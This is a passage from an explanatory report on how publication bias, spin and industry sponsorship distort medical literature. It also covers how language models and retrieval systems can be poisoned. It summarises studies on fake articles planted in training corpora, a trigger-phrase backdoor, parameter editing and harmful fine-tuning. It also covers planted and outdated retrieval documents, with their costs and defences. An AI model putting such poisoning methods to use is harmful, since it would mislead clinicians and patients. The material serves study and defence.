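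*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients were unpublished. The published data overstated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by up to 115% and understated its harms. With all the data, the difference from placebo in remission rates was small enough to be due to chance. Reboxetine did worse than SSRIs, a widely used class of antidepressants, and caused more adverse events than placebo. The paper called it "an ineffective and potentially harmful antidepressant".

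Pfizer replied that reboxetine was "an effective treatment option", according to Fierce Pharma's *Buried data shows Pfizer psych drug 'ineffective'*. The article adds that the FDA never approved the drug. "Ineffective" may have been slightly too strong. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, a later analysis of 522 trials that sought out unpublished data, found that all 21 drugs beat placebo, mostly by modest amounts, and that reboxetine was among the weakest.

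Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as the flu drug Tamiflu, involved far more public money. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of it. The US health department said the drug would save lives and keep people out of hospital. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) traced most and perhaps all such official claims to a single 2003 paper that pooled ten of the manufacturer's trials. The FDA, which is part of that department, knew of those ten trials. It had concluded that they did not show that the drug reduced complications, and it made Roche say so on the label.

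Doshi and colleagues were updating Cochrane's review of the drug and wanted Roche's clinical study reports. Companies write these reports for regulators, and each runs to hundreds or thousands of pages, including the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". It sent only parts of the reports, about 3,200 pages in total, and over the next year and a half gave a series of reasons for withholding the rest, including doubts about the reviewers' independence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) released tens of thousands more pages. Even these incomplete files described serious adverse events that were missing from the published papers on the trials.

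An earlier version of the Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors adults and children 2012* (2013), reported that 60% of patient data from oseltamivir's late-stage treatment trials was unpublished. For the next version, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues obtained 107 full reports on oseltamivir and a similar drug, and relied on those instead of journal papers. They found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3.

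*Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza*, a 2016 summary by the same team (Heneghan, Onakpoya and colleagues), reports one extra case of vomiting for about every 22 adults treated. Cases of pneumonia fell by one percentage point, but in the five trials whose forms asked for more detail about the diagnosis, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers had first rated the trials' risk of bias from shorter versions of the reports. After reading the full reports, they changed 34 of their 62 low ratings to high and lowered none of the high ones.

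Roche called the review's methodology "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. One of the reviewers, Jefferson, had consulted for Roche in the 1990s and in 2014 advised a legal team acting on Tamiflu. But the reviewers made the reports public, so anyone can now use them to check the review's figures. Nobody outside the company and the regulators could do that when governments were buying the drug.

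### Spin in the abstract

Spin affects even trials that are published with the right outcome. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010) examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and selected the 72 in which the treatment showed no statistically significant benefit on a clearly identified main outcome. Two readers checked each of the 72 for wording that emphasised a benefit anyway or drew attention away from the lack of a significant result.

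They found spin in the abstract's conclusions in 42 of the 72 papers (58%) and in the abstract's results in 27 (37.5%). Thirteen papers had it in the title. Counting spin anywhere in the abstract, the total was 49 (68%), according to *“Spin” in wound care research*. The conclusions of the full papers did a little better, with spin in 36 (50%). People who read only abstracts therefore get a more slanted version, and so do AI systems that have only abstracts to work from. (Experiments described later test how language models respond to such wording.)

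The study counted spin regardless of the authors' motives. Authors who have worked on a treatment for years may sincerely think that it works and that their trial was unlucky.

The sample is now 20 years old, but a more recent count from one field is no better. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%) of trials that had failed on their main outcome. Spin also appears in press releases. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* looked at 70 trials, whether or not they had succeeded, and found spin in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the press releases.

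*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials through all three filters in sequence, including the 74 from the 2008 study. The FDA had judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 appeared positive in print because their authors left out or switched outcomes. Another five kept the right outcome, but their abstracts concluded that the treatment worked. About half of the trials had failed, but only 10 of the 77 published papers (13%) had an abstract that gave a fair account of a failure.

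### Who paid for the trial

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable effectiveness results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64% of sponsored ones did. Results and conclusions also agreed less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83), which suggests more spin. The estimate for harms was too imprecise to be useful. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low for conclusions.

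Sponsored studies did no worse than others on the standard checks for bias, such as how investigators assigned patients to groups and how many dropped out. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers conclude that these checks miss an industry bias. A weak comparison drug or a badly chosen dose could produce such a bias. But companies may also pick treatments that are more likely to succeed, in which case some of the difference in results isn't bias.

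The most cited industry-sponsored trials usually favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, and 364 of them (89%) favoured the sponsor. Researchers probably cite successes more than failures, so the rate for all sponsored trials is likely to be lower. A search system that ranks papers by citations would still tend to show its users the most cited trials, with their higher rate of favourable results.

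### Ten trials of one drug

An invented example shows how much selective publication alone can distort the record. A company runs ten trials of a drug whose true effect size is 0.20, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo. The results vary by chance: −0.03, 0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.38 and 0.46. In trials of this size, a result has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so only the last three count as successes.

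Because the trials are all the same size, a meta-analysis gives them practically equal weight and the pooled effect is just the average. For all ten trials it is 2.00 / 10 = 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.29. Now suppose the company publishes only the three successes:

(0.30 + 0.38 + 0.46) / 3 = 0.38

The apparent benefit has nearly doubled, and the confidence interval, 0.22 to 0.54, doesn't include the true value. The three trials agree well, so a standard test for inconsistent results wouldn't flag a problem. Reviewers who could find only these papers might follow every rule and still get the wrong answer. If the company also published the trial that came out at 0.04, the average would drop to about 0.30.

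The following numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows how many sentences a trial gives rise to, and a language model does not learn by counting sentences for and against. Suppose each published trial leads to 100 sentences about whether the drug works, in papers, news stories and web pages, and each sentence repeats the trial's result. If all ten trials are published, the model's training data contains 300 favourable sentences and 700 unfavourable ones, so 30% are favourable. If the company publishes only the three successes, it raises that share to 100% without writing a false sentence. If the 0.04 trial is published as well, the share is 75%.

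The complete record would also mislead anyone who only counted the trials' conclusions, but by making the drug look ineffective. Most of the ten trials failed to show a benefit because 200 patients are too few to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably, yet the pooled result shows that the drug works a little. Publishing everything helps most when the reader, human or machine, combines the numbers instead of counting the conclusions.

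### Registration, results laws and regulators' files

The main remedy so far has been to make investigators announce their trials in advance. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few people used it at first. In 2004 the ICMJE, the committee of medical journal editors, announced that its journals would publish a trial only if investigators had registered it before it began. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law, the FDA Amendments Act, made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of their results.

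A registry entry shows that a trial exists and usually what its main outcome was, so it can expose missing trials and switched outcomes. But somebody has to compare the entry with the paper, though software that links papers to registries might take over that job. Turner and colleagues point out that many journals that officially support the editors' rule still publish trials that investigators registered late or not at all.

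Registration may do less to prevent spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* looked at acupuncture trials that had failed on their main outcome. The abstract's conclusions contained spin for 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and 17 of the 26 unregistered ones (65%). With so few trials, chance could easily produce that difference.

Enforcement of the US results law has been weak. In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues cite an online tracker's estimate that the government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in possible fines. They still think the new rules probably played a major part in improving how trials of newer antidepressants were reported, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have had the same effect without the rules.

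In the sample of 409 highly cited industry trials from 2019 to 2022, the full protocol was available for 359 (88%) and the statistical analysis plan for 336 (82%), but only five had data available to others. An outsider can use a protocol to spot a switched outcome, but needs the data to redo the analysis.

Regulators' files contain the most complete information about studies. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how IQWiG checked documents from 268 studies for 12 items that an assessor needs, such as the method of randomisation and the adverse events. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, entries in results registries on 51%, and journal papers on 46%. The EMA began releasing clinical study reports after a policy change in late 2010, and the FDA posts many of its own reviews online.

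These files have gaps too. A company doesn't have to submit trials to a regulator if it doesn't use them in an application, and the EMA never received full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it hadn't asked for them. Requests for the files can take months or years. The reports are long, which puts off human reviewers but would matter less to an AI system. However, the system won't have the reports if its operator indexes only journal papers.

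All of these measures let people find a distortion after it has happened. Turner and colleagues would prefer to prevent it with Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and makes a preliminary decision on publication before anyone knows the results. By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered the format, but major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

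## Can a small amount of bad text in the training data change a medical model?

Someone who wanted to change a model's answers about a drug could publish web pages that favour it and wait for software to collect them as training text. This is data poisoning, which means placing text where an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it, in order to change the system's output. Researchers have measured how much text this takes by poisoning their own models. Most of these studies used plainly false or nonsensical text, so their results apply only partly to ghostwritten reviews and missing trials.

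### Fake articles in a public corpus

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular public corpus that combines 22 sources. They first sorted the sources by how easily an outsider could add misinformation to them. They called sources with peer review or another strict check "stable" and open web pages "vulnerable". The stable group included PubMed's abstracts and full papers, which contained most of the corpus's mentions of medical concepts. The 2001 report of Study 329 would count as stable by this standard.

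The team targeted some terms in general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, left others alone for comparison, and ran separate experiments on vaccines. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write fake articles that looked like research papers but contradicted accepted practice. One was a study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the research. The fakes averaged 600 tokens, and 50,000 of them cost less than $100, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

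The researchers then trained models from scratch with the fakes mixed in. The smaller models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the fakes. The larger ones had 4 billion parameters and trained on 104.7 billion tokens, with shares of fake text as low as 0.001%. (NYU Langone says that the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but that doesn't match the supplement.)

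To test for harm, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. Clinicians judged whether hundreds of these passages were harmful, without knowing which model had produced them. The poisoned models produced harmful passages more often. The smallest share of fake text that caused a statistically significant increase was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model.

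Yet the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. These are sets of questions such as MedQA, whose 1,273 test questions come from medical board exams. The questions span all of medicine, so probably few of them involve a poisoned term. Most also ask a model to pick from listed options, whereas the harm appeared in text the models wrote freely. Models this small may also score little better than guessing, in which case their scores could not fall much.

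Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm: instructing one poisoned model to keep to evidence-based medicine, giving it the closest match from 23 million PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning another on 16,407 medical questions with answers. But neither model had the instruction-following training that commercial chatbots get, so the first two remedies might work better in a real product.

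### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The researchers had more success with a screen that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Their graph, BIOS, holds 416,302 of these facts about 21,706 concepts. GPT-4 first breaks an answer into statements of the same form. A smaller model then looks for the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the resulting combination, the software flags the statement as potentially harmful. A denial, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", passes if the graph doesn't contain the claim being denied.

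The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score, a kind of average of the two, was 85.7%. These numbers look better than they are because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%. Together, the four figures imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If one answer in a hundred were harmful, which might be nearer to ordinary use, fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would be harmful.

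The graph's origin is a bigger problem when the literature itself is distorted. The developers of BIOS used software to compile it from PubMed's papers and abstracts. If enough articles claim that a drug works for some condition, the claim can end up in the graph and will then pass the screen.

### What 0.001% amounts to

A share of 0.001% is one token in 100,000. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that gives:

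104.7 billion × 0.00001 = 1.047 million tokens

1.047 million / 600 = about 1,745 articles

At the prices the team paid, those articles would cost less than $3.50.

DesignWrite's work for Wyeth allows a rough comparison with a real publication campaign. Nobody has published a word count for its 50-odd papers and 50-odd abstracts and posters, but if each paper has 8,000 tokens and each abstract or poster has 400, 50 papers and 50 abstracts or posters would total 420,000 tokens. The table applies that estimate to the corpus in the experiment and to two larger, hypothetical ones.

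| Size of training corpus | 0.001% of it | Fake articles of 600 tokens | Campaigns the size of DesignWrite's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104.7 billion tokens | 1.05 million tokens | 1,745 | 2.5 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10 million tokens | 16,667 | 24 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 150 million tokens | 250,000 | 357 |

Large models train on trillions of tokens, so one campaign's papers would make up far less than 0.001% of the training data. The share gets closer to that figure when other texts repeat the papers' claims, as hundreds did with the five-sentence letter about opioid addiction.

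Bad text's share of the whole corpus may also be the wrong measure, since most of a corpus has nothing to do with hormones. A new drug might have only a few dozen papers, and its maker may have paid for most of them. In The Pile, the names of specific medications were among the rarest medical terms the team counted.

### The 250-document study

In another experiment, the share of bad text hardly mattered. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to change the model at every size, and 100 were too few at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the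 training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the same as the rough estimate for DesignWrite, but the models learned something very different from a medical claim. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it, so a doctor who never typed the phrase would never see the effect.

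A medical belief also has competition. Presumably the trigger phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the training text, so the clean text did nothing to contradict what the 250 documents taught. That may be why extra clean text made so little difference. The claim that a hormone pill protects the heart has to compete with every honest text on the subject. (An invented disease has no such competition at first, as in the case of bixonimania, discussed later.)

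In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this behaviour slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. They did not test whether the effect of either trigger would survive the realistic fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The study is evidence against the idea that a huge corpus automatically dilutes a small amount of poison, but it doesn't show that 250 articles can change a model's advice about a drug.

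### Planted preferences and stories

Experiments without a trigger resemble marketing more closely. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Invented conversations made up 0.1% of the text, and they always favored one product over its rival or repeated a factual error, such as that California is larger than Texas. The bias survived fine-tuning and could affect anyone who asked about the subject. But 0.1% of that corpus is 100 million tokens, as much text as about 240 campaigns the size of DesignWrite's.

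Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested much smaller amounts of poisoned text. One of their three tests compared the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna, and the others used car and aircraft makers. The team measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the average was 52.5% without poisoning and 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens, or about 520,000, favoured the chosen company. That number of tokens is close to the estimate for DesignWrite.

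After ordinary fine-tuning on clean text, however, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Even with a hundred times as much poisoned text, the difference after fine-tuning was only 2.6 points. So fine-tuning seems to remove most of a planted brand preference, at least on this test and in models far smaller than commercial ones.

Results on direct questions can be misleading, though, because they may not carry over to other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, taught models false capital cities, then tested them in a game. In each game, a fixed rule used only the model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. All eight models preferred the false capital on nearly every direct question, but the rule picked it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games.

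The mismatch also ran the other way in an experiment where researchers replaced the true statements in the training text with false ones, then retrained the model on the true ones. The retrained model preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the rule gave the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. When the original text had included true statements alongside the false ones, the rule gave the right card in 82.7% of games after retraining. This case is closer to medicine, where bad papers usually appear among better ones.

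The same researchers also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arson arrests. When models were trained on the posts, 15 of their 36 answers about the fires stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 when models were trained on neutral text.

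Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson" instead of charges, the models asserted arson arrests in 58% of answers. When it gave the wrong number with the careful wording, they never asserted arson arrests. This is the closest thing to a test of spin in training data, because the misleading description affected the answers even though the number was accurate. But it covers only one story and one model, and in the main experiment the posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than any drug campaign could reach.

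### Tampering with a finished model

Someone with access to the model itself doesn't need to plant text on the web. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical statements by changing about 1.1% of a model's parameters. They tested 1,025 statements. The altered models favoured the false claims even when the researchers reworded the questions, and their performance on a general test of language ability did not change.

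In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning instead. They trained models on 1,000 summaries of real hospital records, paired with either sound or harmful advice, and tested them on another 200. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a Covid-19 vaccine in 99.5% of cases after training on sound advice and 20.4% after training on harmful advice. It recommended a dangerous drug combination in 0.5% of cases after the sound training and 60.2% after the harmful training. Scores on medical benchmarks mostly changed by less than four points, so once again these tests would not have exposed the problem. But the models gave harmful advice more often as the number of harmful training examples increased, and for some tasks the effect levelled off only when about three quarters of the examples were harmful.

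An outside marketer would not normally have this kind of access. Those who have it include the model's developer, a vendor that adapts it for hospitals, and a contractor who prepares the examples. Anyone can also share an altered copy of an open model. Yang and colleagues name drug companies among the parties that might exploit such methods. A hospital can lower the risk by getting its models from suppliers it trusts, but those models may still have learned from distorted literature.

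### Filters and the volume of correct text

Developers filter out much of the web text they collect before training. Graf and colleagues used one public filtering system to estimate how often comments planted under web articles would reach the training data. Only 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. When software extracted the text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments came through, and 5.5% of these then passed the filters. A planted comment would therefore reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750. Web advertisements were even less likely to get through, because the software that collects pages for training usually doesn't capture their text, so they are unlikely to influence a model this way.

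The filters select pages by features such as language, repetition and general quality, and don't check facts. They removed pages with ordinary comments nearly as often as pages with planted comments. A ghostwritten review in a respected journal would easily pass these filters, and a developer who gives journal articles extra weight would increase its influence.

The other main defence is the volume of correct text. In the experiment on The Pile, the training data included a large part of the medical literature, yet fake text making up 0.001% of the data still had a measurable effect. This is evidence against relying on volume alone, although the models were small and had not been trained as chatbots.

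The subject of the additional text also matters. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the affected countries, the false capitals appeared in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. Training on the true capitals suppressed them. A false claim about a drug may therefore persist until a model trains on text that contradicts it. For some drugs that text is missing, as most of it was for reboxetine before 2010.

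### From planted text to slanted papers

A model trained on the published papers about the older antidepressants would learn that nearly every trial had succeeded, even if nobody had poisoned the data. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues more generally that publication bias is itself training data, because a corpus with few failed experiments teaches a model too little about failure.

The argument is plausible, but no published study appears to have tested it directly by training one model on company-sponsored papers and another on independent papers about the same drugs, then comparing their advice. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related experiment. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, give several models only what was known at the start, and ask how likely each trial was to succeed. If the models have inherited the bias,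 they should be too optimistic about the trials that failed. However, they could also be too optimistic because their developers fine-tuned them to sound encouraging.

Slanted papers may have a weaker effect than fake ones. A slanted paper usually contains some accurate data and a few caveats, which the fake articles lacked. The training data can also include criticism of a slanted paper. For example, a current model's training text probably includes the BMJ's reanalysis of Study 329 and years of news about the lawsuits, which may well outweigh the original paper.

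But unlike planted web pages, slanted papers pass the filters, and other researchers cite them for decades. They may also make up most of the literature on a new drug. A model is therefore probably less likely to go wrong on the notorious old cases than on a recent drug whose maker ran nearly all the trials and whose critics have not yet seen the data.

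## Can a few documents change the answer of a system that looks things up?

A company that plants text for training has to wait until a developer trains a new model, and its text is then mixed with billions or trillions of other tokens. With retrieval, the next answer can draw on a document once the operator's software adds it to the index. The model may read only five or ten passages before it writes, so two slanted ones could be a large part of what it reads.

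### How the software picks its passages

The software represents each passage and each question as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A passage about heart attacks and one about myocardial infarction have similar lists even if they share few words.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

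Here *q* is the question's list and *d* is the passage's. To get *q* · *d*, the software multiplies the first number in one list by the first in the other, the second by the second and so on, then adds the results. It then divides by the lengths of the two lists, |*q*| and |*d*|, so that only their directions affect the score. Real lists are long, but the calculation is the same with two numbers. A question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A passage at (1, 0) would score 0.6.

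The software ranks the passages by this score and gives the first few to the model. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used lists of 1,024 numbers and retrieved the 50 closest passages. The basic version of their system gave the top five to the model. Some systems add a second model that reorders the passages, but it also ranks them by relevance.

The formula has no term for the size of a trial, how investigators assigned the patients or who funded it. A press release can outrank a Cochrane review if its wording is closer to the question. Developers could add such terms (a later section covers weighting documents by quality), but Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) report in *HealthContradict* that work on biomedical retrieval has mostly focused on relevance. The basic ranking also doesn't account for balance. It scores each passage separately, so if the five closest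 passages all describe the same trial, the model gets all five.

### Four passages from one sponsor

Suppose a doctor asks whether the fictional blood thinner from the first section is better than the older drug for an irregular heartbeat. The similarity scores in this example are also made up.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract of the company's trial: strokes fell by a third | 0.91 | Company |
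| 2 | Review signed by an academic: a major advance in stroke prevention | 0.90 | Company |
| 3 | Second paper on the same trial: fewer strokes in patients over 75 | 0.88 | Company |
| 4 | Study of hospital records: more serious bleeding | 0.87 | Public funder |
| 5 | Conference abstract on the same trial: fewer strokes within six months | 0.86 | Company |
| 6 | Independent review: one fewer stroke and one more serious bleed per 100 patients | 0.85 | Public funder |

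The model reads the first five passages. It may well answer that several studies favour the new drug, although one raised a concern about bleeding. All five passages are relevant and, apart from some praise in the review, accurate. But the company's four passages all rest on the same 20,000 patients, so the "several studies" are one trial. The passage that would have helped the doctor most scored 0.01 too low to be included.

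This wouldn't be unusual. If the company paid for 40 of the 50 passages about the drug, and sponsorship doesn't affect the ranking, the top five will include four of the company's passages on average. For about 31% of questions, all five will be the company's. A company can raise its share by publishing more papers about the same trial, which is roughly what a publication plan does.

### Conflicting health documents

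*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an early attack that plants documents for language models to retrieve. According to the summary in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, the attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time with five texts planted per question in collections of millions of documents.

The strongest experiment on health questions is by Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They used 22 questions about Covid-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled web documents on each question as helpful or harmful. The team added fake documents that a language model had written, put one document at a time into the input of six models, and checked whether the answers took the right side. These are the results for GPT-5 when the question was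 neutrally worded:

| Document given to GPT-5 | Right answers, general health | Right answers, Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, written by people | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Most effective type of fake | 2.6% | 31.1% |

A single bad web page therefore hurt the answers more than a single good one helped them, at least on general health. The models held up better on Covid-19, perhaps because developers had trained them harder against misinformation about it. If so, that protection won't extend to a little-known drug.

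Real systems normally supply several passages, so the tests with mixed evidence are more informative. In these tests, the team gave GPT-4.1 ten passages. When eight were helpful and two were misleading, it answered the neutral general health questions correctly, whichever kind of misleading passage it got. When eight were fakes of the most effective type and two were helpful, it was right about 4% of the time, even when the question's wording hinted at the correct answer. The larger group always came first, which might have contributed to these results, but order made little difference in a separate test with one helpful and one misleading document.

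In another test, a standard ranking model selected the ten passages, and about 94% of those it selected for the general health questions were fakes. But more than three quarters of the documents were fakes, which would be true of few real indexes.

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues' test has 920 cases drawn from 81 health questions. Each case has two real documents, one that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. GPT-4o, told to answer from the documents, was right in 97.5% of cases when given only the correct document and 64.5% when given only the incorrect one. When given both, it was right in 94.5% of cases if the correct document came first and 81.1% if it came second. Order mattered in this test, but the two studies together don't support a simple rule about where to put the best evidence.

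Without documents, GPT-4o scored 77.5%, only four points more than it would have scored by always answering "no", which was correct in 73.5% of cases. It did better when given both documents, which contradicted each other. Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, did slightly worse with both (about 80%) than with neither (82.4%).

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions about medicines and found that contradictions between very similar medical abstracts made the answers less accurate. Similarity ranking tends to retrieve such abstracts together because they concern the same drug and condition.

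### True but one-sided text

Most of these misleading documents made false claims, but much of what companies pay for is true. *Factual Yet One-Sided* comes closer to commercial influence than the other experiments here, because every planted passage was meant to be accurate. The team took 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. A language model used real sources to write short passages that argued one side of each topic. Two people checked 252 of the 588 passages and, after settling disagreements, judged that all 252 made supported claims and clearly took the intended side.

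The team added two, four, five or seven passages per topic, all arguing the same side, to a collection of about 52,000 documents, mostly on other topics. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered the questions using the top five retrieved passages. Another model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. Without planted passages, the average score was 0.04.

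Planting seven supporting passages per topic raised the average to 0.37, meaning supportive answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points. Planting seven opposing passages lowered it to −0.33. In each case, the planted passages made up an average of 18.9% of the passages arguing about a topic. Planting two per topic, or 6.4%, still moved the average to 0.12 when they were supporting and −0.13 when they were opposing. Even with seven planted per topic, fewer than two of the five passages the model read were planted. Four models from other developers also shifted towards the planted side, though Google's Gemma 4 moved much less than the rest when the passages were opposing.

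A fact-checker would have approved each of these passages, just as one would approve a company's accurate papers about its own drug. But the questions were about public policy, on which a model may have no firm view. The instructions also limited the model to the documents and barred it from saying they were insufficient. A medical system's answers might shift less if the model could draw on its own knowledge.

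The team's defence balances the passages after they are ranked and before the model answers. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 passages as supporting, opposing or neutral. The software then picks the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one, searching down to rank 50 if necessary. The model also gets a warning that the documents may be unbalanced. With seven planted passages per topic, the defence moved the average from 0.37 to 0.02 in the supporting test and from −0.33 to 0.02 in the opposing test.

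The warning alone did little, leaving the averages at 0.26 and −0.29, since a model can't weigh arguments it hasn't been given. Choosing passages that differ in content, a common way to add variety, was also less reliable than balancing. In the opposing test it let through slightly fewer planted passages than balancing did, but the answers stayed more slanted (−0.15, against 0.04 for balancing without the warning). Passages can use different arguments and still support the same side, as the company's four passages about the blood thinner did.

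On a question about electronic voting machines, the classifier labelled two passages as opposing the machines because they sounded negative, but the passages supported the machines by attacking online voting. The model therefore received four planted passages instead of three. The classifier could make the same mistake with a paper that promotes one drug by criticising its rival.

Retrieving equal numbers of documents from each side is also the wrong target for many medical questions. If good trials show that a treatment doesn't work, reserving two places for documents that support it would make the answer worse. If the unfavourable trials are unpublished, as most of reboxetine's were, the software may find little to fill the places reserved for that side. Balancing by sponsor might suit medicine better than balancing by opinion, but the index would need to record who paid for each study.

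### Outdated documents

A document can also mislead because it is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice, 87 of them medical. One concerns the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. The researchers asked the model about each reversal without documents, then asked again with one outdated recommendation in its input, and counted how often it was right the first time but not the second.

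GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own. After reading one outdated document, it no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of them (89%). The rates were much lower for law (26%) and software (11%), though the samples were small.

The 89% may overstate the risk in ordinary use. In some tests the researchers told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned in training, and they don't report whether GPT-5.5 got this instruction. In two small models, the instruction roughly doubled the failure rate on medical questions, from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen. But even without it, these models lost about a third of their correct answers, which is still a lot, and operators of medical systems often tell the model to rely on the retrieved text.

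Showing the dates didn't help much either. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was meant to be answering. The larger Llama model correctly switched from the old advice to the new in 7 cases. When the input stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the model switched in at least 47. The models could use this information but rarely worked it out from the dates. An index that stored an end date for each recommendation might therefore prevent many of these errors, although someone would have to keep it current.

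As a defence, the researchers tested a ranking that takes account of age:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier advice

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the new ranking reduced the share of lost answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the share fell from 62.1% to 52.9%. Without dates, the ranking made little difference, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document.

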